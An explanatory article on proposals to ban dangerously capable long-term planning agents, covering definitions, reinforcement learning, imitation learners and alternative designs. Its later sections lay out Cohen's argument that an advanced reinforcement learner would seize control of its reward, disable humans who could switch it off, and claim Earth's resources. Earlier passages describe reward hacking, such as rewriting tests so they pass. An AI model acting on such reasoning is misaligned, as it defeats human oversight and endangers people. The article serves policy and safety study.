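# Restricting the development of dangerously capable long-term planning agents

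## Planning agents and the ways AI is regulated

Some researchers and legislators have proposed restricting artificial intelligence (AI) systems based on their capabilities and how far ahead they plan, regardless of how they are used. The best-known proposal is *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in April 2024, which argued that governments should ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. A long-term planning agent (LTPA) is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. An LTPA is dangerously capable if it can escape human control and cause catastrophe, or if its developers gave it enough resources that it might be able to. The reason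 for a ban is that testers may have to give a system the opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would, as the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), where Cohen was a research fellow, explained in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024). Members of the US Congress have since included related ideas in bills.

### Agents, plans and rewards

An AI agent is a program that acts on its surroundings to reach a goal. For example, an agent can book a flight on the airline's website, whereas a chatbot only recommends one. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses*, a guide from November 2026, describes products that carry out multistep tasks once a person states the outcome, work around the clock in the background, and alert the user when a step needs approval. Their most common use is writing software.

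Suppose a firm asks a coding agent to move its billing records from an old database to a new one. The agent reads the existing code, lists the necessary changes in order, and edits the first file. It then runs the firm's automatic tests, reads the error message, and edits again, and may continue this way for several hours. The list is a plan, meaning a sequence of actions selected for its overall result. Later steps depend on earlier ones, and the agent may accept a temporary loss, such as an hour with the old database offline, to complete the move. Verbs such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation here and don't imply consciousness. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes the same caution in its survey of 30 AI agent products.

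The model inside the product only produces text, and scaffolding turns that text into action. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) describes scaffolding as usually a simple piece of software that connects the model to the outside world. In the billing example, the scaffolding sends the model the firm's request and a list of tools. The model writes a command, perhaps to run the tests, and the scaffolding executes it and sends the result back to the model. The cycle repeats until the work is done or the agent gets stuck.

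Turning a chatbot into an agent takes so little extra software that people other than the developer can do it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model was not autonomous on its own, but people quickly adapted it to browse the web and to design and run chemistry experiments. A law against building a certain kind of agent must therefore specify whether the builder is the company that trained the model or the person who added the software.

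Long tasks are harder than short ones because each step is another chance to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, and the agent cannot repair a mistake, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, an agent finishes a hundred-step task about 37% of the time; at 99.9%, it finishes about 90% of the time. Toner and colleagues made this general point to explain why the agents of 2024 were of so little practical use. The formula underestimates real agents, which catch some of their own errors, but it shows how a small gain in reliability can make much longer tasks feasible.

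Reinforcement learning is the training method that matters most to the argument for a ban. The system tries actions, a program or a person returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that actions followed by more reward become more frequent. For the coding agent, the reward might be one point for every test that the finished program passes. In the simplest case, the procedure favors actions that increase the total reward over a whole run, *r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T*, where *T* is the number of steps. An action that brings no immediate reward can still increase this total if it raises later rewards, and with a larger *T* those rewards can be further in the future.

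That number is only a stand-in for what the firm wants. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that researchers trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. It left the track and turned in circles indefinitely, collecting points without finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. A coding agent could do the equivalent by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. More capable systems may be more prone to reward hacking, since they are better at finding unforeseen ways to score highly. The paper cites experiments in which reward hacking increased abruptly with larger models or longer training.

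Developers first train today's language models to predict human text, which makes them imitation learners (systems trained to reproduce human behaviour rather than to maximise a score). Developers then apply reinforcement learning. Cohen called the result an "unholy hybrid" in a September 2024 interview with Jakub Kraus for the Center for AI Policy Podcast, and attributed its strength to the imitation. He would exempt pure imitation learners from any ban.

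Both stages count towards training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to make the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference compute is what the trained model uses while it runs, including its reasoning before it acts. The billing agent uses more inference compute with every hour it works, and nobody can calculate the total in advance because it depends on what customers ask for. Inference use is no longer small. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. A legal threshold set in training compute does not count any inference compute.

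### Three kinds of rule

Regulation by application sets requirements for particular uses of AI. A legislature might require anyone who sells or operates software for ranking job applicants or reading medical scans to meet a standard. Chan and colleagues found that this approach was dominant in 2023. The European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, sorted systems into risk tiers by type of data use and deployment setting, and British plans regulated applications sector by sector. The researchers judged that neither covered the development of agentic systems, which could be risky in themselves and could also underlie products in many sectors at once.

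Capability-based rules impose duties according to what a system can do, before anyone has decided how to use it. Bengio and colleagues recommended policies that are triggered automatically when AI reaches set milestones, so that strict requirements take effect early if progress is fast and relax if it slows. For systems that could circumvent human control, they wanted governments to be ready to license development, restrict the systems' autonomy in important social roles, or halt development altogether. The ban on dangerously capable LTPAs is also a capability-based rule. It is stricter than licensing because no licence would be available for such agents until researchers learn how to verify that they are safe. Any capability-based rule also needs a measurable proxy for the ability it targets.

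Liability and criminal law apply after someone has behaved badly or suffered harm. Toner and colleagues list agency, contract, tort, property and insurance law among the fields that already bear on agents. Bengio and colleagues would hold developers accountable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including those that foreseeably follow from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they cannot predict. An advantage of this approach is that legislators don't have to define an agent or guess at a threshold. Cohen defended SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that the governor later vetoed, on similar grounds, arguing that a company whose model carries no serious risk would face minimal liability, so the burden would fall mostly on the dangerous models. But he also said that the bill was not really about loss of control, the state in which people can no longer correct,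 stop or replace a system. Liability is poorly suited to a harm that severe, because it needs a court, a claimant and a defendant who can pay, and none of them might survive.

Regulating AI by application can leave the development of general-purpose agents unregulated. Staufer and colleagues excluded single-domain agents from their survey but included Claude Code, which Anthropic advertises for programming, because it can perform general-purpose tasks by writing code. If a law required checks on hiring software, a small firm might still give such an agent access to its mailbox and tell it to fill two vacancies. The agent might then write a short program that scores the applicants, and invite the best five to interview. A court may well hold that the firm used hiring software, so the law would cover this use. But the agent's developer never sold hiring software, and the same agent may be renegotiating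 a supplier's contract the next morning. The law would not have applied to the decision to build such a general system. Nor would a rule of this kind address the risk that a very capable planner might escape during training or in-house testing, because the system would not yet have an application to regulate.

A ban on LTPAs would also miss some harmful systems, such as a crude scoring formula that cannot plan but can still discriminate against job applicants. Restricting LTPAs would therefore not remove the reasons to regulate hiring tools.

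### From degrees of agency to a ban on building

The idea of sorting systems by how much they act on their own has its clearest early statement in the work of Chan and colleagues, who wrote for researchers on fairness and accountability in computing. They declined to draw a line between agents and everything else. In its place they named four characteristics that raise a system's degree of agency, especially in combination:

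- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its makers had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict over a long horizon.

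Chan and colleagues illustrate agency with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and compiles the notes; a more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest, including deciding which papers are relevant. Autonomy alone does not make a system agentic. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues do not consider them agentic because the robots' actions affect only the intended product within the factory. The following year, Toner and colleagues listed similar characteristics but treated the complexity of the agent's environment as a separate one.

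Chan and colleagues therefore tentatively suggested that society might agree on a threshold of agency and forbid systems above it in consequential sectors such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. This is a hybrid policy, because whether a system is forbidden depends on both its agency and its application. They did not specify a threshold, but called for research on metrics that could be used to set one. They also warned that agency can emerge from general improvements in a model even where its designers did not intend it, which is a problem for any legal definition based on the designers' intent.

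*Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024) still treated agency as a matter of degree and emphasized planning: systems with relatively high agency can adapt, plan and act open-endedly over long time horizons, while image classifiers sit at the low end. In April, Cohen and colleagues went further by making long-term planning the defining feature, adding a test of capability, and moving the prohibition from deployment to development. Chan and colleagues had worried chiefly about damage that accumulates while systems are in use, such as the public losing control over decisions or a few companies gaining too much power, which a bar on deployment can address. Cohen and colleagues were concerned about systems escaping human control, which could happen before deployment, so a rule against it has to apply before the system exists. Three of the five people who wrote the April paper, Bengio, Hadfield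 and Russell, also signed a broader paper by Bengio and colleagues a month later, which made the milder request that governments be prepared to license or halt AI development. Support for some rule based on capability thus seems to have been wider than support for an outright ban.

The *Science* paper was concerned with future systems and did not treat those of 2024 as existentially dangerous; Cohen told Kraus that the chatbots of the day were reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones". At the workshop behind the report by Toner and colleagues, participants asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a library in Washington, D.C., and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. By November 2026, OpenAI claimed that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, though they failed 75% of complex coding tasks concerned with inference, according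 to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the testing organisation METR, found that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026); the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations the models designed useful. METR estimated that Anthropic made two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in a single year, with human researchers still in control of the process, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*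 Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate the agents' abilities, since data from inside OpenAI and Google show them managing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. He disputes the size and speed of the advance, but he too calls the present capabilities impressive.

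## What makes a system a long-term planning agent

The core rule of Cohen and colleagues is that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs", with strict controls on the resources for building them. The ban therefore covers only systems that are both long-term planning agents (LTPAs) and dangerously capable. A system meets the capability test if its developers trained it "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities" (quoted in Osogami, 2025, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*).

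In the Center for AI Policy interview, Kraus read the definition of an LTPA aloud to Cohen, who did not dispute it. Cohen wanted lawmakers to write the definition into law and add proxies for capability, so small differences in its wording could decide whether a company may build a system. He also conceded that the definition is not limited to harmful systems. In theory, some LTPAs would be "not only benign but magnificent", but nobody has a solid understanding of what they are or how to make them.

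### The definition clause by clause

An algorithm can "produce plans" without carrying them out, so the class is wider in this respect than the usual idea of an agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* places systems that only aid human decision-making at the low end of agency, but a program that gives a general a campaign plan and then stops could still be an LTPA. "Produce plans" does exclude systems whose output is a label, a translation or a picture. "Plan" has to include a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each situation the agent may meet, because Cohen told Kraus that long-horizon reinforcement learners are the central example of an LTPA in current research, and reinforcement learners typically compute one action at a time from the current situation instead of writing out a list of steps.

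The system must also "prefer plan A over plan B" because of what it expects each plan to achieve. Suppose the goal is a total of rewards. The expected value of plan *A* over a horizon of *H* steps is

*V_H(A) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H | A]*,

and the system prefers *A* to *B* when *V_H(A) > V_H(B)*. A program that follows a fixed recipe makes no such comparison, however long the recipe. Neither does a program that outputs whichever plan a person would most probably have written.

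It is less clear whether a language model that reasons one step at a time makes the comparison. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) distinguishes such reasoning from planning. Suppose the billing agent can either delete the old database, which frees space and looks like progress, or copy the records first. An agent that scores only the next step may delete the database and have nothing left to copy. Beam search, which keeps several candidate sequences, does not reliably help, because it ranks them with the same scores. The paper's three minimal requirements for coherent long-horizon planning are that the agent explicitly evaluates future states, uses their value to judge the earlier choices that led to them, and avoids committing too soon. By this standard, a chatbot that lists numbered steps has not necessarily planned anything. In some environments where every step-by-step strategy provably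 fails, looking a single step ahead is enough to avoid the failure.

"A given goal" could mean a goal that somebody supplies or just some particular goal. The billing agent's user supplies its goal in words, but a reinforcement learner has to infer its goal from rewards and may infer one that nobody intended. The broader reading is more sensible because it covers this case, which is one of those that worried Cohen. Neither reading requires the goal to be large or open-ended, so winning a board game counts.

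"Over a long time horizon" refers to how far into the future the system considers consequences, not how long it runs. A thermostat may run for twenty years while responding only to the present temperature, and a program could choose a forestry plan for the next century in under a minute. The definition doesn't specify a number of hours or years, so a legislature would have to choose a measure.

### Five systems

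On what seems the most natural reading, the definition sorts five kinds of system as follows.

| System | Does it rank plans by expected result? | How far ahead? | Is it an LTPA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman chess engine | Yes | To the end of the game | Arguably |
| Delivery-route optimiser | Yes | Usually a day | Probably not |
| Pure imitation learner | No, it predicts what a person would do | It has no objective over time | No |
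| Language model with further reinforcement learning | To some extent | To the end of a training episode | Depends on the episodes |
| The same model in another firm's scaffold | Yes, if the scaffold compares plans | As far as the second firm chooses | Yes, if the horizon is long |

A chess engine is a purer planner than any chatbot, since it searches through sequences of moves and will sacrifice a queen to win twenty moves later. Whether this counts as long-term planning depends on whether the horizon is measured in moves or minutes. The ban would not apply to a chess engine because it is not capable enough: its actions are moves on a board, and it cannot represent the people who could switch it off. A regulator who used training compute as the only proxy for capability might still ban a very large chess engine, and Cohen accepted that his proposal would produce false positives.

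A delivery-route optimiser can order ten stops in 3,628,800 ways, and it picks the order that it predicts will take the least time or fuel. It is designed to plan for a goal that the firm gives it, and it falls outside the definition of an LTPA only because its horizon is too short. A version that chose warehouse sites for the next thirty years would be an LTPA, but it would still be harmless because it could do nothing else. Without the capability test, a ban on LTPAs would therefore outlaw a good deal of ordinary logistics software.

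A pure imitation learner can also produce a thirty-year plan for warehouses. But it would choose words by how likely a person would be to write them, so a bad plan typical of human planners would score higher than a brilliant one no human would think of. It therefore fails the test of preferring plans for their expected results.

### Language models as weak reinforcement learners

Language models trained with reinforcement learning are harder to classify. Cohen considered the models of 2024 weak reinforcement learners because their strength came from imitation and because, as he told Kraus, the reinforcement-learning algorithms developers used on them were "just not that good".

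The usual training method also holds reinforcement learning back deliberately. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners tied to a "base policy", the model as it stood after learning to predict text. In simplified form, training maximises

*E[reward] − λ · KL(π‖β)*,

where *π* is the new policy, *β* is the base policy and *λ* sets the strength of the tie. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base. If the base model would take an action once in a thousand times and the new policy always takes it, the divergence is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The developer gives up some reward in return for behaviour that stays close to what people do.

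Cohen and colleagues found that, at least in theory, a model tied to an imitator can still come close to maximising reward, so it should not share the imitator's exemption merely because the two are similar. An ideal imitator in a new situation cannot be sure what the human it imitates would do, so it must give some probability to actions that the human would never take. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability. The researchers proved that, once something unprecedented happens, there is a nearly reward-maximising policy whose divergence from the imitator is small. This divergence is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the goal, the unprecedented event and one further number in the shortest possible computer programs. For a goal such as "maximise total reward", the description is very short. More human data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

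The proof concerns an idealised imitator that no computer could run. To test whether it applied to real models, Cohen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Mixtral, an openly available language model. The base model rarely gave simple behaviours a very low probability, and the trained agent exploited this. They described the result as bad but not catastrophic, and thought that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. Still, the work weakens any argument that a reinforcement learner should be exempt because it began as an imitator.

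Cohen's low opinion of the reinforcement learning itself is out of date. In early 2025, Osogami listed models that developers had optimised specifically for reasoning, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning has since brought large gains in coding and mathematics. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a shift among practical agents towards long tasks, in which the model and its tools run in repeated cycles, record their progress, and check their results.

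These changes do not establish that today's models are strong long-term planners in Cohen's sense. Training on a thousand short mathematics problems improves a model's skill but does not extend its planning horizon, because each reward arrives within minutes. A reward that arrives only at the end of a week-long project would teach the model to rate early steps by their late consequences, so even an agent that picks one step at a time would behave like a planner. There seems to be no public measurement of how much of current models' training takes this form, or of how much of their ability comes from it rather than from imitation. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* also provides evidence against strong planning, reporting that the early commitments of step-by-step agents grew into failure over long tasks. Reinforcement learning probably contributes far more now than it did when Cohen spoke, but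 the planning horizon of the resulting models remains uncertain. A regulator could reduce that uncertainty by asking developers how long their training episodes last and when the rewards arrive.

### When another firm supplies the planning

A second firm can add planning through the scaffold it builds around a model. *Plan-and-Act* (2025), for example, describes a scaffold for tasks on websites. The scaffold prompts a language model to write a "global plan" in numbered steps, each of which may need several actions. It then passes the plan to another component, the executor, which clicks, types and scrolls. The system is designed to produce plans, but the instruction to write a plan doesn't require the model to compare it with alternatives.

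Other scaffolds do make the comparison. Osogami describes external controllers that break a task into parts, give the parts to a language model and search among the answers. The simplest method, best-of-*N* sampling, samples *N* answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a firm uses a pure imitation learner, which the ban would permit, to generate business plans. If one plan in a thousand is exceptional, a single request has a 0.1% chance of producing one, while a thousand requests have a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of producing at least one. A second program estimates each plan's profit over ten years and keeps the plan with the highest estimate. The combined system prefers plan A to plan B for its expected result over a long horizon, although the model inside it does not.

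The second firm has therefore built an LTPA, perhaps with a few hundred lines of code, while nearly all the capability came from the first firm's training run. If the law covers only the model, neither firm has broken it. The second firm has broken it if the law covers the whole system, but that firm may be small, hard to find and one of thousands. Cohen and colleagues partly address this with the other half of their core rule, the controls on resources, because a very capable model is itself a resource for building a dangerous planner. But a permitted model may then need almost as much supervision as a prohibited one.

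### Imitation learners

Cohen would exempt pure imitation learners however capable they became. He granted to Kraus that predicting human text may require greater-than-human intelligence, since a model might do elaborate calculations to slightly improve its guess at what a relaxed essayist will write next. But it would then "waste" that ability on producing an essay no better than the essayist's. As imitation improves, the model's behaviour gets closer to a human's but does not surpass it. If one imitator supervised another, the result would resemble an organisation of humans, which Cohen thought a good thing to build.

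This confidence has some mathematical support. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the person it copies. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the person for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B a probability of 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator then takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.3. If any plausible model rules an action out, the imitator never takes that action by itself.

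The researchers proved that if an event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the person in charge throughout, its probability stays bounded when the imitator takes over. Requests for help also become rare. In a toy example about recommending restaurants to a travel agency's fussy clients, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. The guarantee holds only if the person's behaviour matches one of the imitator's initial hypotheses and the person remains available. The proof does not cover an ordinary language model, which does not reserve probability for asking for help.

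Cohen also conceded that someone might unlock an imitator's hidden ability by retraining it towards another objective. He found this plausible but was unsure how easy it would be. Under a ban, a legal imitator could therefore need little more than retraining to become an illegal planner. It also matters that the imitator copies people. Osogami describes agents that might work out a plan by slow search and then retrain themselves to produce similar plans immediately. This retraining can technically be imitation, but the system imitates a planner that may be better than any human. Such a system would qualify for an exemption for "imitation learners" but not for one limited to "imitators of human behaviour".

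Bengio, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, has since co-written one that is more sceptical of imitation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that imitating humans may be no safer than reinforcement learning, because imitators inherit undesirable human traits and may amplify them. People pursue goals, deceive one another and resist being replaced. Cohen argues that there is a limit to how capable an imitator's behaviour can be, but a faithful copy of an ambitious person would still be ambitious, and a company could run a million copies.

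### The boxed myopic agent

Cohen has also worked on a reinforcement learner that would escape the ban through its short horizon. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, called it Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. A myopic agent has an objective that covers only a short episode. The design works as follows:

1. An operator enters a sealed room that contains the computer. The door locks and an episode begins.
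2. The agent prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
3. The agent chooses its text to maximise the rewards still to come in this episode, and gives no weight to those of later episodes.
4. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. Any steps that remain receive a reward of 0. A time limit ends the episode if the operator stays too long.
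5. The operator walks out with whatever the agent has explained. The next episode starts when an operator returns and the door locks again.

Suppose the agent could persuade the operator to seize a power station for it. All the episode's rewards would be fixed before the operator reached the station, so the scheme could not increase their total. The agent may fully understand how its words would change the outside world, but this knowledge does not affect its choice because its objective excludes those changes. It could still give useful advice about next century's sea walls, provided the operator judged the advice before leaving.

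The argument assumes that the agent has correct beliefs, which it must first learn. A clever agent might also suspect that its true reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, and try to get the operator to alter that number after leaving the room. The 2019 paper therefore gives less weight to models of the world that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that also tracks the outside world should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. If that assumption holds and the penalty is severe enough, the agent will probably eventually settle on a model that gives it no reason to interfere outside. However, the theorem doesn't say how many episodes this would take, and no computer could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over.

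Even then, the agent benefits from convincing the operator, so its answers are only as reliable as the operator's ability to tell correct answers from merely convincing ones. Cohen and colleagues considered this flaw tolerable because the operators could discover the error later and try again. The commercial drawback may be greater, since Cohen admitted to Kraus that an agent in a sealed room could not deal with the economy at high speed. A firm that wants an agent to answer its customers has little use for one that cannot communicate with them until someone opens the door.

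The definition of an LTPA depends only on the planning horizon, so it would exempt more than this design. An agent with hour-long episodes and a live internet connection might also escape the ban, even though the safety argument requires both the short episode and the room. Within that hour, the agent could affect the outside world in ways that raise its reward before the episode ends.

### Scientist AI

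Bengio's alternative, the "Scientist AI" proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would have no goal. Its world model would generate causal theories to explain observations, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. If a doctor asked how likely a drug was to lower a patient's blood pressure, the system would return an estimate without having a goal that depends on whether the doctor prescribes the drug. The proposal also includes measures against agentic behaviour arising unexpectedly.

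Such a system would not be an LTPA, because it does not rank plans by how well they serve a goal. But a user could do the ranking. If someone asked it for the probability that each of a thousand plans would make a company dominant by 2040, then carried out the plan with the highest probability, they would have built a long-term planner from a question-answering system. The proposal also uses the Scientist AI as a guardrail around more agentic systems, which assumes people are still building them. If the ban succeeded, a guardrail would have less to do, though it might still be useful for agents below the capability threshold.

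### Whether "designed to" means intended to

All these exemptions depend on the phrase "designed to". Cohen used a narrower phrase when he told Kraus that the law should stop people from making very capable systems that are "explicitly designed to be maximally competent at pursuing long-term goals". Chan and colleagues had used a broader one, "designed/trained", in describing long-term planning as a characteristic of systems. If the law covered only systems explicitly designed for long-term planning, a company might train a model on month-long projects and tell the regulator that it had only wanted a helpful assistant. Courts infer intent from conduct in other areas, such as insider trading, but usually after the offence, which would be too late here.

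Planning can also appear even when no one designed it. Model-free reinforcement learners are not given a model of the world for looking ahead. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* describes using neuroscience methods to look for implicit planning in such agents, on the grounds that reward and other simple scores give an incomplete picture of what an agent knows or will do next. An imitation learner could also develop implicit planning, since predicting a grandmaster's moves well may require working out what those moves will lead to.

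A law could avoid the question of intent by classifying systems by what they do. But the regulator would then have to wait until a system existed and examine it for planning, perhaps with tools like those of the neuroscientists. That would give up the main advantage of a ban on building.

Cohen suggested a better test later in the same interview, though he did not present it as one. He would forbid people to run "algorithms that would produce arbitrarily competent plans" with enough compute to be dangerous. Applying this test means looking at the criterion by which training selects behaviour, and at what would happen if the developer kept adding compute. With unlimited compute, an imitator becomes a perfect copy of a person, and a boxed myopic agent becomes extremely good at earning rewards before the door opens. A reinforcement learner with month-long episodes approaches the best possible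 month-long plan. An inspector could read the criterion from the training code before the run begins, without asking what the company hoped to achieve.

On that reading, a firm that rewards success over long periods has designed a long-term planner even if it never calls it one. The test would still miss a planner that emerged inside a system trained to imitate, because the training criterion doesn't reward long-term planning. Cohen's argument about imitation implies that such a planner would do little harm as long as the system keeps imitating. The argument doesn't apply once somebody retrains the model or puts it in a scaffold that searches among its answers, so the law would have to treat either step as building a new system.

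## The argument that capable planners would escape human control

The case for banning capable planners builds on an argument Cohen made two years earlier with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. Their paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (*AI Magazine*, 2022), concludes that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably seize control of the process that supplies its reward, and that people would probably not survive its efforts to keep control. Cohen stressed in the Center for AI Policy interview that he was making a claim about one category of agent, not predicting whether anyone would build one.

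Cohen also gave Kraus a two-step version of the argument. First, very advanced reinforcement learners are likely to be extremely good at maximising reward. Second, truly maximising expected reward requires eliminating potential threats to it, including people who might switch the agent off. He called this version "not quite careful enough" but thought the longer argument supports it.

A small calculation shows what the short version needs. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.8 a day by doing its job, and could earn the maximum of 1 a day if it controlled the reward itself. Taking control would cost *d* days without reward and would fail with probability *f*, in which case people would switch the agent off for good. Over a horizon of *H* days, the attempt pays if

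*(1 − f)(H − d) > 0.8H*.

With *d* = 30 and *f* = 5%, removing the threat is worthwhile only if the horizon is longer than 190 days. If the chance of failure were 20% or more, it would not be worthwhile at any horizon. Removing the threat is therefore the agent's best plan only if the agent has both a long horizon and a good chance of success. The calculation also assumes that the agent regards control of its reward signal as a way to get more reward, which is what the longer argument is meant to establish.

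### The box and the camera

Cohen explains the thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. In it, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent does not know how the world works, so it must learn which actions make the number rise.

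After a while, two models of the reward fit everything the agent has observed. In the "distal" model, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the "proximal" model, it equals the number the camera records. These numbers have never differed, so past data cannot favour either model. But the agent could test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward would then match the paper, and the agent would have to give up the distal model.

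From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees for as long as possible. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter's summary in The Conversation, describes the result as a fortress around the camera. Asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" might damage it, and the agent can always reduce those risks a little further by using more energy. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, including what they need to grow food.

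One of the podcast's hosts asked why the agent would not do something easier, such as altering its own memory so that the reward always reads 1. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch it off, so altering its memory would be worthwhile only if the agent had also made sure that nobody could interfere. An agent that cared only about reward would keep building defences even when it was nearly safe, if more defences could raise the probability of a million years of maximal reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷.

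The box makes no mistakes, so this failure differs from that of the boat in CoastRunners, whose designers rewarded the wrong thing. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that more careful designers could avoid the problem by choosing a better reward. But any reward has to reach the agent through some physical process, and a capable enough agent might interfere with that process.

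### Six assumptions

As Cohen set them out on the podcast, the argument's assumptions are these:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information when the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not begin with a strong bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments to tell the two models apart are cheap.
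5. Some course of action open to the agent would let it take control of its reward and keep people from interfering.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent in a game that it is possible to win.

The assumption about hypotheses is most plausible for agents that learn new tasks as they go. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a long series of video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to guess early in each game what earns points, test the guess, and use the result in the remaining rounds. He thinks some difficult and valuable work is similar. For a narrow task, however, a system may succeed with habits acquired in training, without forming any hypothesis about what the task is for.

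The next three assumptions together determine whether the agent runs the experiment. Suppose it gives the proximal model a 1 in 100 chance of being right. By holding up the paper for one step, the agent loses at most 1 unit of reward. If the proximal model is right, the agent might gain an extra 0.2 at each of the next million steps, so the expected benefit of knowing is 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 2,000. If the agent instead began with odds of a billion to one against the proximal model, the expected benefit would be about 0.0002, and the experiment would not be worth running. A short horizon also reduces the benefit, so the argument does not apply to a sufficiently myopic agent.

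Cohen thinks rational planning is avoidable, because he has designed an agent that lacks it. This appears to be the pessimistic learner he describes later in the interview, which keeps several plausible models of the world and judges each action by the worst prediction among them. Suppose three models predict rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for an untried action, and all three predict 0.6 for a familiar one. An ordinary agent that trusts the models equally would try the new action, because its average predicted reward is 0.63. The pessimistic learner would compare 0.1 with 0.6 and choose the familiar action. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act and learns from what happens. Cohen expects that such an agent could outperform people while avoiding radically new actions, such as killing everyone. But he also thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will produce rational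 planners unless developers make a special effort to build something else.

### Bias towards the intended goal

An agent that plays only chess is an exception to the assumption about bias. "I get reward for winning at chess" is a far simpler theory than one in which the agent is a program on Earth and a computer could record a win that never took place, so the agent would never take the second theory seriously. But an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras, computers and the people who run them can represent the proximal model with little added complexity.

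Perhaps developers could create the bias on purpose. One of the hosts suggested holding the paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen pointed out that the developers would need a signal for this, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. Enough such exceptions might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would ignore it. Cohen hoped people would investigate this but did not claim it would work.

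Alex Turner makes a more basic objection in a post called "Reward is not the optimization target". The podcast's host explained it by comparing training to dog breeding. A breeder breeds from whichever dog in each litter does a task best. After many generations the dogs do the task very well, but none of them has ever sought the breeder's approval or known about the selection. Similarly, reward determines which versions of a system survive training, but the resulting system need not represent reward at all. A system that doesn't represent reward would have no reason to consider whether its reward comes from the box or the camera.

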